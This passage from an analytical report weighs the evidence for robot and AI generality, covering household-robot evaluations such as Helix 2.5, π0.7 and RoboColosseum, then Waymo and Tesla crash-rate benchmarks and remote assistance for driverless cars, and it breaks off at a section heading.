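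The new model, Helix 2.5, succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts in a blind evaluation, according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 爱范儿. If the results of attempts in the same home were as alike as in the earlier example of ten kitchens, the true success rate is probably between about 46% and 67%.

Figure also tested a model that had the same training in the three chores but had never learned from Index, the company's huge collection of data on human behaviour. That model succeeded 9% of the time, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). Both models were new to the homes, so the Index data account for most of the robot's success there. If Index consists mainly of video, this result counts against Rodney Brooks' doubts about learning from video, at least for chores that tolerate errors as well as these do.

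The rooms, furniture, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but it had been trained on the chores. According to a Korean summary, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), Figure had collected data on each chore in other places and made a separate version of the model for each one. An AI model and human reviewers checked that none of the test objects appeared in the data for the three chores.

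No single chore in the test made up more than 1.90% of Index, but 腾讯科技 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that rate, 1.9% of one day's additions would be about 960 hours, so the robot may have learned from far more towel-folding than any person ever sees.

The all-or-nothing rule makes the robot's score lower than its success rate on individual objects. If the robot cleared all 14 toys 56% of the time, and the attempts at each toy were independent, it would put away any given toy about 96% of the time. The 56% figure is closer to what a householder would notice.

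### New instructions in strange kitchens

Physical Intelligence has tested a wider range of tasks than Figure, but in fewer homes. Black and colleagues made their numerical comparisons of π0.5 in unfamiliar mock-up homes, where conditions were controlled and repeatable, and used three real homes for the most realistic test.

A year later, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. They wrote 14 sequences of three to six instructions, including rearranging objects, using furniture and wiping up spills. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or the intermediate π0.6. This scoring is more forgiving than Figure's, because a robot gets credit for the instructions it follows even if it doesn't finish the job.

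The same researchers varied the wording of the instructions. All three models could pick up a spoon when told to in plain words. When told to pick up "the object I would use to eat soup", π0.7 did much better than the two older models, and better still when it was also given a generated picture of the goal.

Another experiment tested whether the robot would follow an instruction that contradicted its training data. In that data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues told the robot to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. A model that had only learned what usually happens at a messy table would tidy up as normal. The older models had trouble following the reversed instruction, and π0.7 was much better at it. In a different reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, π0.7 needed the generated pictures to succeed.

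Newer models therefore cope better with unusual wording, but whether a robot works can still depend on the wording. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes a company researcher, Shi, on an early experiment with an air fryer. The robot succeeded 5% of the time at first, and 95% of the time after the team spent about half an hour improving its explanation of the task. Shi blamed the team's poor instructions, which is fair, since the robot evidently had the physical skill. But a householder would not know which phrasing works, so the robot would fail for them.

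The episode also shows how easily a developer can tune to a test without changing the model, by rewriting the robot's instructions until it succeeds. The success rate measured afterwards on that task is weak evidence of how the robot will do on the next task, for which nobody has yet found wording that works.

### Tasks that nobody can rehearse

The best protection against this is to let someone else choose the task, at the last moment. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, did so on a large scale between 17 September and 28 October 2026. They placed robots in offices, libraries, parks, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China, and hired up to 30 full-time operators. Each comparison in their open test went as follows:

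1. An operator chooses objects that happen to be at the site, sets up a task that the robot could feasibly do, and writes an instruction.
2. Software assigns two of the eight AI systems and hides their names from the operator. It favours pairs whose relative ability is still uncertain, which saves trials.
3. The robot attempts the task under one system. The operator puts everything back, and the robot tries again under the other system, with the same instruction and time limit.
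4. The operator records which system did better and how far each one got, and rates the difficulty of the task from 1 to 10.
5. A statistical model uses all the results to estimate the ability of every system and the difficulty of every task together.

The last step is necessary because a system might do well just by drawing easy tasks. The model assumes that a system of ability θ completes a task of difficulty β with probability

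P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If the task's difficulty is two units above the system's ability, the system succeeds about 12% of the time. The estimated difficulty of a task goes up when both systems fail and down when both succeed. The operators' ratings are a starting guess, which the results can override.

The open test had 5,699 comparisons, each with its own task. Developers could not collect data for the tasks in advance because operators had not yet invented them, and the operators could not favour a system because they didn't know the systems' names. Developers can still specialise in the robots and camera positions, which are fixed. If the test runs for years, operators will probably return to certain kinds of task, and developers could prepare for the most common ones.

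*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) had already shown that the basic method works. Evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks for one type of robot arm and compared seven models in more than 600 pairs of attempts. Their comparisons ranked the models more accurately than the usual test, which uses a fixed set of tasks in one place.

Rankings of robot systems can depend on where they are tested. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split their sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. On two of the robots, both rankings put roughly 85% of pairs of systems in the same order. On the SO-101, a cheap single arm, the figure was only 59%, and chance would give 50%. Testing that arm at only half of the sites could easily have put a different system first.

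The people who run these tests are rarely complete outsiders. Several people who wrote RoboColosseum also built MolmoAct2, which came first among the five specialised robot models in all six categories of task. Hiding the models' names makes biased scoring unlikely. But the two-armed robot uses the MolmoAct2 team's camera and arm arrangement, and on two of the robots the competing models trained on that team's data. This may have suited MolmoAct2 best. Karl Pertsch of RoboArena also co-wrote π0.5 and π0.7. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), another large test on real robots, was set up by employees of the robotics company Dexmal and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that also took part in RoboColosseum.

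### How to read a 13% success rate

MolmoAct2 completed between 6% and 13% of the tasks in each category, which ranged from picking things up to handling cloth and using tools. No system was dependable in any category. Together, the systems succeeded 30.7% of the time on tasks that operators rated from 1 to 4 for difficulty, but only 0.4% of the time on those rated 9 or 10, where they usually made almost no progress.

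Robots that fail more than two-thirds of the easier tasks are far from general manipulation. But the operators invented the tasks, so the success rate depends on how ambitious they were, and with different operators it might have been 5% or 25%. The ranking of the systems is more reliable than the percentages, because both systems in a pair faced the same task.

It would help to know how often a skilled person could do the same tasks by steering the same robots. *RoboDojo* (2026), a smaller test with 18 fixed tasks on three types of robot, includes such a comparison. It gives ten models ten attempts at each task, and has people who each have more than 1,500 hours of experience steer the robots under the same constraints.

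The 13% also doesn't directly measure how well the best private models perform. The open test included Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from April 2025, but not π0.7 or Helix 2.5. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that outside developers could start to train and run the company's latest models over the internet. If the terms allow it, independent testers could now try those models on tasks that Physical Intelligence has never seen.

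### General-purpose models at the controls

Three of the eight systems in RoboColosseum (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) are general models that people mostly use for writing, programming and other work on computers. In 901 comparisons between one of these and a specialised robot model, the general model got further in 394 and the robot model in 265, with 242 ties.

Results varied widely between models. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12.1 percentage points more of the task than its specialised opponents and GPT-6 Astra completed 11.0 points more, while Grok 4.7 completed 7.5 points less. The model with the highest estimated ability also varied by robot. It was GPT-6 Astra on the Franka, a research arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 on the SO-101 and on a two-armed robot.

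This is probably the study's most important result for treating manipulation as a sign of general AI. GPT-4 had done badly at choosing steps for π0.5, but the set-up was different, so the two results don't measure a trend. If each new general model turns out to be better at moving a robot, even though its makers did little work on robots, then skill at manipulation is partly a by-product of general ability. Manipulation would then be a better indicator of general AI than it is when a company has to build the skill chore by chore.

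For now, though, the general models are competitive at robot manipulation, but every system still does it badly. The same models can do a great deal of difficult work on a computer, and their failures with cups and drawers show that their ability to handle objects is still far behind.

### What a hundred demonstrations change

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how well the five specialised models learn tasks from demonstrations. They chose five tasks for each of four robots. For each task, operators steered the robot through 100 demonstrations, using the same robot and place as in the test. Each model trained on those demonstrations and then had 25 attempts, with the objects in varying positions.

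| Robot | Best model | Success rate | Worst model | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SO-101, a small, cheap arm | GR00T N1.7 | 82% | LingBot-VLA v2 | 37% |
| Franka, a research arm | π0.5 | 84% | G0.5 | 16% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | π0.5 | 94% | GR00T N1.7 | 20% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | All five | 0% | All five | 0% |

On the three robots with arms on a fixed base or trolley, the best models were fairly dependable at jobs they had practised. On the Franka, π0.5 came last of the five in the open test, where it had no practice, and first after the demonstrations. The comparison covers only five models, and the tasks and starting versions also differed. Still, a robot's performance on a job it has been taught seems to be a poor guide to how it will handle a new one, and robot companies mostly show their robots doing jobs they have been taught.

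One task for the pair of arms was cleaning a table. π0.5 succeeded in all 25 attempts after 100 demonstrations, whereas the ten-year-old in LeCun's example needs only one demonstration. A hundred is a small number for robotics, but these demonstrations came from the room where the test took place.

The humanoid failed in all 625 attempts at putting a plate in a rack, carrying a box, folding a towel, loading a washing machine and hanging up keys. In the same season, Figure's humanoids were folding towels in strangers' homes, with the company's own hardware and vastly more data. The result therefore applies to these five models, with this amount of training, on this robot, and doesn't establish a limit for humanoids in general.

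A robot can also practise on its own. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, which uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. This raised the success rate and the number of successes per hour. Ai and colleagues then added records of such attempts to the training of π0.7. The single general model matched the specialised versions at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and was faster at building boxes and folding a varied mix of laundry. When trained without these records, it was slower and less successful. These results suggest that practice can make robots more reliable at familiar jobs, but π0.7 is still less reliable at unfamiliar ones.

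### Credit for half a job

Many robot studies report partial progress on a task, either instead of success or alongside it, and the two scores can differ greatly. In the RoboColosseum test, MolmoAct2 got a laptop lid nearly shut in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven. Its progress score was 80% and its success rate was 28%.

Ai and colleagues score some of π0.7's longer tasks in the same way. Changing a bin bag is worth 12 points. A robot that opened the cupboard, took out the bin, pulled out the full bag and then stopped would score six points, or 50%. That would leave a bag of rubbish on the kitchen floor and no bag in the bin, which is arguably worse than if the robot had never started.

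Progress scores are still useful to researchers. On the humanoid, every model had a success rate of zero, but average progress ranged from 13% to 23%, so the scores showed differences between models that the success rates did not. Progress scores can also show early improvement on hard tasks. But the success rate on whole tasks is a better measure of how close robots are to doing housework, and it is a reason for suspicion if a study reports only progress.

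The shirt-folding comparison between π0.7 and human operators is more informative than most because it includes both success rates and the share of steps completed. The success rates were nearly equal, but the people completed 90.9% of the steps and π0.7 completed 85.6%. Each operator made only three attempts, so the test was too small to detect a difference of about ten percentage points. Ai and colleagues told the operators to aim for success, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot or the people would have been faster.

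### From a video to a claim of generality

Figure's chief executive posted a video of Helix 2.5 on the social network X on 17 September 2026, where it had 1.4 million views (Adcock, 2026). In the post, Adcock called the ability to generalise, or work in places the robot has not seen before, the "holy grail for robotics". A second post contained about four hours of footage from the rented homes.

The footage and the written results together are better evidence than most companies provide, which makes them a good example of how much a video leaves out. A viewer could draw a series of increasingly ambitious conclusions from it, each of which needs more support than the one before:

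1. The robot tidied this room. The video does show this. It also shows a person handing the robot the basket for the toys, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), so the robot had a little help.
2. It did the work on its own. Footage can't establish this, because a person steering the robot could be in the next room. Viewers have to rely on Adcock's statement that the robot acts on its own, and on the rule that a safety intervention counts as a failure.
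3. It works at a useful speed. Tidying the room took about a minute and a half, which is respectable. Folding four towels took more than five minutes, and most adults could do it in about one. Some videos hide slowness by running fast. Physical Intelligence's October announcement includes a clip of a partner's robot at double speed, with a label that says so.
4. It usually succeeds. For this a viewer needs the number of attempts and the number of failures. If every attempt had lasted a minute and a half, all 420 would fill ten and a half hours, so four hours of footage probably omits most of them. The written results supply the missing figure, which is 56%.
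5. It would do as well in other homes. Thirty homes are far more than most tests include. But they were all in one region, and all were homes that a company could rent and in which its staff laid out the toys and towels. A cluttered flat with a dog in it might be much harder.
6. It can do housework. Nothing in the test supports this. The robot had trained for three chores, and nobody asked it to do a fourth. The evidence for such a claim would be a test like RoboColosseum, in which someone unconnected with the company walks in and chooses the chore.

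Novelty is often the hardest of these to judge, because a video doesn't show whether the robot has trained in that room. Physical Intelligence acknowledged in 2025 that even impressive demonstrations were typically designed for one environment, often with data collected in the same scene that appears in the video.

Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids opening doors, hanging up clothes and resetting a bedroom in under two minutes. Their model, Helix 02, needed data from the place where it was going to work. According to 爱范儿, Figure said when it released Helix 2.5 that the new model's success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes had caught up with Helix 02's at a single site. That implies that the older model succeeded roughly 56% of the time in a familiar place. If the rate for the bedroom was similar, the robots would have failed there more than four times in ten.

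A company can produce such a film without cheating by filming until the robot succeeds. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in five independent takes. One that succeeds 13% of the time, like the best systems in RoboColosseum, has a 94% chance of at least one success in 20 takes.

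## Crash records of driverless cars

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required operators of driverless cars to report their crashes. Outsiders can therefore examine the cars' failures as well as their successes, whereas robot makers can choose which attempts to show.

A count of crashes isn't much use by itself. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled because its fleet drove so much more, while its crashes per mile fell. To judge how well the cars drive, researchers have to divide crashes by miles and compare that rate with human drivers' rate on similar streets.

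### How to build a human benchmark

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Count the driverless cars that had a crash of some chosen severity, such as one that injured somebody.
2. Divide by the miles that the fleet drove with no human driver.
3. Work out the same rate for human drivers from police records and traffic estimates, using the same kinds of road in the same places. This is the human benchmark.
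4. Correct the benchmark for crashes that nobody reported to the police, and for differences in where people and driverless cars drive.

A driverless fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it is comparable to the national rate of crashed vehicles, not of crashes. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, and Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. Waymo points out that this makes 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using 1.9 instead of 3.3 for the comparison makes the fleet look nearly 1.8 times as bad as it is.

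The correction for unreported crashes is also large. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, which would make the true number 47% higher than the police count (1/0.68 ≈ 1.47). Crash counts for driverless cars hardly need this correction, because the cars' sensors detect very slight contact and the company must report it if anyone alleges an injury. In 41% of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo reported, the impact changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour.

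Location matters because some districts are more dangerous than others. As an invented example, suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. The city's average is then 2.8 crashes per million miles. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should instead be compared with a benchmark of 4.8. If the fleet crashes twice per million miles, its crash rate is 29% below the city average, but 58% below that of people driving the same mix of areas. Waymo introduced an adjustment of this kind in March 2025 (Waymo, 2025), and it has a very large effect in San Francisco.

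### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's data for its 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 give the following rates.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

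Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 predicted from the benchmark. Only about three were serious, compared with a predicted 58. Chance has more influence on such a small count, and the 95% interval is roughly 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes than predicted. All these figures include crashes that somebody else caused.

The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a careful driver has less control over them.

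Waymo has an interest in the results, since its researchers built the benchmark and the company uses the figures to promote its service. However, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, and anyone can download the data and redo the calculation. The crash reports are also public, but outsiders have to rely on Waymo for the mileage figures.

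The benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. This keeps the comparison fair, but it means the 82% figure isn't evidence about driving at freeway speeds.

The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit every city. Without it, the benchmark falls to about 2.56 and the reduction in injury crashes falls to 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries don't use this correction.

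### The independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by removing from the driverless record the crashes that an ordinary person would not have reported, rather than by adding estimated crashes to the human record.

The study started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. This fell to 736 after excluding those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. Three reviewers read the written description of each remaining incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two reviewers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. In total,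 159 crashes qualified, including the doubtful ones.

Driverless Waymos had 64 of the 159 crashes, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49 for human drivers.

Judging crashes from short descriptions is subjective, so Teoh and colleagues checked their decisions against the federal records. The records showed police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers had judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. The researchers concluded that they had probably counted too many driverless crashes. But those percentages imply that the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted. If Waymo's rate rose in proportion, it would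 be about 1.45, which is still 64% below the human rate.

Another seven of Waymo's 64 crashes may have involved injuries of unknown severity. Counting all seven as injury crashes would lower the reduction from 81% to about 72%.

The study's analysis was independent, but the miles and crash descriptions came from Waymo. Teoh and Kidd had also written guidelines for this kind of study with Waymo researchers. Such collaboration is normal in a small field and is no reason to dismiss the result. But the two analyses share some assumptions, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the researchers had never worked together.

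### Why San Francisco has two answers

The IIHS results vary widely between cities. The table shows them beside Waymo's results, with crashes per million miles in brackets, first for Waymo and then for human drivers.

| City | IIHS, all reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | IIHS, injury crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo, injury crashes, through June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 76% fewer (1.10, 4.63) | 81% fewer (0.25, 1.33) | 71% fewer (0.56, 1.95) |
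| Los Angeles | 71% fewer (1.16, 4.01) | 78% fewer (0.39, 1.73) | 65% fewer (0.86, 2.49) |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer (1.56, 2.40) | 76% fewer (0.31, 1.27) | 90% fewer (0.67, 6.71) |
| Austin | 4% more (3.60, 3.48) | None (0, 1.42) | 84% fewer (0.52, 3.25) |

The Austin result in the IIHS study comes from two crashes in about half a million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true rate could be almost 90% lower than the human rate or nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there.

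In San Francisco, the IIHS figure of 35% and Waymo's figure of 90% measure different things. The IIHS figure is the reduction in all crashes that a person would report to the police, including those that only damaged the cars. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a 76% reduction.

The 35% is probably too low for another reason. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests it may reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the human figures fit that explanation. Injury crashes make up 53% of the crashes that police recorded in the San Francisco area, but only 29% in Phoenix. This is probably because many minor crashes in the Bay Area go unrecorded, rather than because fewer happen there, and the missing crashes make human drivers look safer than they are. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting a crash ($300, against $1,000 in California) probably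 adds to the difference.

The rest of the gap, between 76% and 90%, comes from the difference in benchmarks. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not run its service at the time. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which gives 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure.

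The other cities allow a check on this. Dividing the IIHS injury rates by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes gives 1.96 for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, compared with Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. The two methods therefore agree closely where location makes little difference. In San Francisco the same calculation gives 1.87, and Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times that. Driving in the densest part of a dense city may be that much more dangerous than driving around the whole bay, but the adjustment for location strongly affects Waymo's overall result. San Francisco accounts for over half of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts, and leaving it out lowers Waymo's overall reduction from 82% to 73%.

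A deliberately harsh test would compare Waymo's own injury-crash rate for its cars in San Francisco, 0.67, with the uncorrected IIHS rate for human drivers, 1.27. The cars would still have 47% fewer injury crashes. Waymo has an advantage whichever benchmark is used, though its size depends heavily on the choice.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a safety test that doesn't need police records. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which other people make for harm a driver may have caused. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. A later study covered about 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

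Because Waymo's cars are newer than most, the later study also compared them with just the cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer claims for damage and 90% fewer for injuries. Modern brakes and safety features therefore explain very little of the difference.

Liability claims also track driving mistakes more closely than crash counts do, because a driver who is hit while stopped is usually not liable. That may be why the reductions are larger than in the IIHS study. But Swiss Re's claims data are harder for outsiders to check than police records, and Waymo took part in this research too.

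### Empty cars, slow streets and drunk drivers

A crash can't injure a car's occupants if the car is empty. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars that crashed were empty.

Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its car as well as inside, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard. It had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, which matches the injury result. The IIHS data allow a rough estimate of the bias. Of the 33 crashes with people in the Waymo, 15 caused injuries or had an unknown outcome, compared with six of the 31 with an empty car. If the share had been as high for empty cars as for occupied ones, the reduction on this measure would have been about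 66% instead of 75%. The objection is therefore correct, but it accounts for only a small part of the advantage.

Slow streets could make Waymo's crashes milder. Almost half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, although nearly a quarter of the human records gave no limit. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody has published how many miles each group drove at each limit, but it probably matters most for serious injuries. Night driving may have the opposite effect, since crash rates are higher late at night and taxis do a lot of their work then. Neither study adjusts for night driving.

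Another criticism is that the average driver is a poor standard, because human crash rates include drivers who are drunk, tired, aggressive or looking at their phones. Streetsblog calls the human standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car safe. Waymo has a computer model of an alert, sober driver, but it can't turn this into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive while alert and sober. To match Waymo, though, a group of careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate below 18% of the average on the same streets. Some may manage that, but it would be hard because crashes caused by other people would count too.

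David Zipper of MIT wrote in January 2026 that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver (quoted in Grzelewski, 2026, *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*). The IIHS study, published six months later, answers this well for the average driver. It doesn't settle it for professional drivers, because Waymo could find no public crash and mileage data for taxis and ride-hailing that would support a full comparison.

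Streetsblog also objects that empty taxis add traffic. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the safety benefit. This understates Waymo's case. If its cars have 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, they would have to drive about five and a half miles for each human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. The extra congestion is a fair complaint, but it is irrelevant to how well the cars drive.

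### Tesla's robotaxis

According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, most companies other than Waymo don't disclose their driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Tesla, however, has released enough data for rough estimates.

Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in the summer of 2025, with an employee in each car to stop it in an emergency. By early 2026 the cars had been in 14 crashes, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The news site Electrek estimated that they had driven about 800,000 miles, which works out to about one crash per 57,000 miles. Grzelewski notes that this is nearly four times the crash rate that Tesla gives for human drivers.

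The comparison is much weaker than it sounds, because few drivers would call the police about most of the Tesla crashes. One Tesla had backed into a pole or tree at 1 mile an hour, and another was standing still when it and a bus collided. EVwire's *Full Tesla Robotaxi crashes Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* gives an average speed of 5.9 miles an hour for the first 17 crashes.

TechSpot's *Tesla robotaxis crashing more often than human drivers* used a crash rate for human drivers of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one per 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. The first rate equals 2 crashes per million miles, close to the national rate of 1.9, so it seems to be a rate of crashes rather than of crashed vehicles.

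A rough correction is to assume that 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to report, the share that IIHS found for driverless cars generally. Tesla would then have had about three such crashes in 800,000 miles, or 3.8 per million, close to the human rate of 3.48 in Austin. The true share may be higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts shortly before Tesla's service began. The employees on board must also have prevented some crashes. The early record therefore can't show that Tesla's software was four times worse than human drivers, or that it was as good.

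In late 2025 Electrek calculated one crash per 62,500 miles for Tesla and one per 98,600 for Waymo. Both figures came from the federal reports, but most of Waymo's crashes dated from before the change in the reporting rules, while all of Tesla's came after it. Waymo's count therefore included scrapes that Tesla would not have had to report, so Waymo's real advantage was probably larger. Waymo (2025) had to allow for the same change in its own data.

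The most recent figures come from a blog that is very critical of Tesla. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026, including 24 with no employee on board. Tesla's cars drove nearly two million miles without an employee in that time, so they crashed about once every 83,000 of those miles.

That doesn't establish the claim in the blog's title. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the 24. If there were no others, the cars did better than both benchmarks for Austin, since two million miles would bring about three injury crashes at the IIHS rate and six or seven at Waymo's. But one crash is too few for a firm conclusion, and Tesla's taxis have also been driving in other Texas cities.

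Motorhead also argues that the record is getting worse, because crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September, but the miles driven may have risen faster. In July, Tesla's head of AI said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. If that was the total so far, the crash rate fell from roughly one per 42,000 miles before August to one per 108,000 afterwards. Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" is no more reliable than Motorhead's argument, since its cars were already having about three reportable crashes a month.

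Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi designed to have no steering wheel, crashed eight times in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Nobody can judge whether that is a lot without knowing how many miles the cars drove.

Tesla also publishes favourable crash rates for its supervised software, but these measure a person and a machine together. In a letter to NHTSA, two senators complained that Tesla had compared its own crashes in which airbags inflated with human drivers' crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader group that includes much milder crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They added that Tesla counts a crash only if the software was on within five seconds of it, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Tesla would therefore leave out a crash in which the driver took over ten seconds before impact.

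### Driving skill and understanding

Waymo's record is strong evidence of skill at ordinary city driving. In the IIHS study, its cars ran into the back of another car only twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, 40% below the human rate, although chance could explain the difference. If the cars often braked for no reason, other drivers would probably hit them from behind more often than usual. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten of the 64 crashes.

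There is also some evidence that the skill carries over to new places. The reductions in injury crashes in Waymo's newer cities, 84% in Austin and 87% in Atlanta, are at least as large as in Phoenix, where the public service began. But Waymo mapped each city first, so these results don't show how the cars would do in an unmapped one.

Crash rates are much weaker evidence of common sense. A driverless car can crash less often than human drivers because it avoids speeding, drunkenness and distraction, even if it understands no more about the world. Many failures of understanding also don't cause crashes. Streetsblog mentions Waymos that blocked emergency vehicles and drove past school buses, incidents that count towards the crash rate only if the car hits something.

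Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a car meets some rare situation every 10,000 miles. Waymo's fleet would have met about 27,000 of them by June 2026. Even if all 182 of its injury crashes had happened in such situations, more than 99% of the situations would have ended without anyone being hurt. The crash rate would be the same whether the cars had understood these situations or just stopped and waited for advice.

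## How much human help driverless cars and working robots need

Crash rates and counts of completed tasks depend on both the machine and the people who help it. A Waymo taxi has nobody at the wheel, but its software can send a question to a remote worker. People also reset working robots that get stuck and sometimes operate them from a distance. To judge how much of the performance is the machine's own, an outsider needs to know how often people help and what they do.

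### From a confusing scene to an answer

Suppose a Waymo reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an odd pattern, and its software can't tell which lane they close. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the exchange then goes as follows:

1. The software sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. Meanwhile it stays in control of the car and keeps looking for its own answer.
2. An agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
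3. The agent replies. The reply may mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.
4. The software checks the reply against what its sensors now show, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. If the car stops and can't continue, a roadside crew may have to come and move it.

On one blocked, narrow street, a human agent guided a Waymo into a private driveway, which the cars normally avoid, so that a truck could get past.

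In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice and the machine keeps control of its own movement. In teleoperation, the person controls the movement directly, so a slow connection is much more dangerous. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports median one-way delays of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels 1.7 metres during the shorter delay and 2.8 metres during the longer one. A delay of 300 milliseconds is easily acceptable for advice about traffic cones, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that it can make remote driving dangerous.

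However, the agent also needs time to look and think. Markey had asked seven companies about their remote staff, and his office published their replies together. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explained that the company's driverless trucks should stay safe even if nobody answers a request, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the requests aren't designed to help avoid collisions. The car in the earlier example would have reached the parked van in under three seconds, so it would have had to deal with the cyclist without help.

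Remote staff can learn of a driverless car's mistake too late to stop it. In San Francisco in 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, dragged a woman about 20 feet as it tried to pull over after an accident. Fortune (2024) reports that the software had already misclassified the accident as a side collision and begun to pull over by the time a three-second video reached remote agents in Arizona.

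### Advice and remote driving

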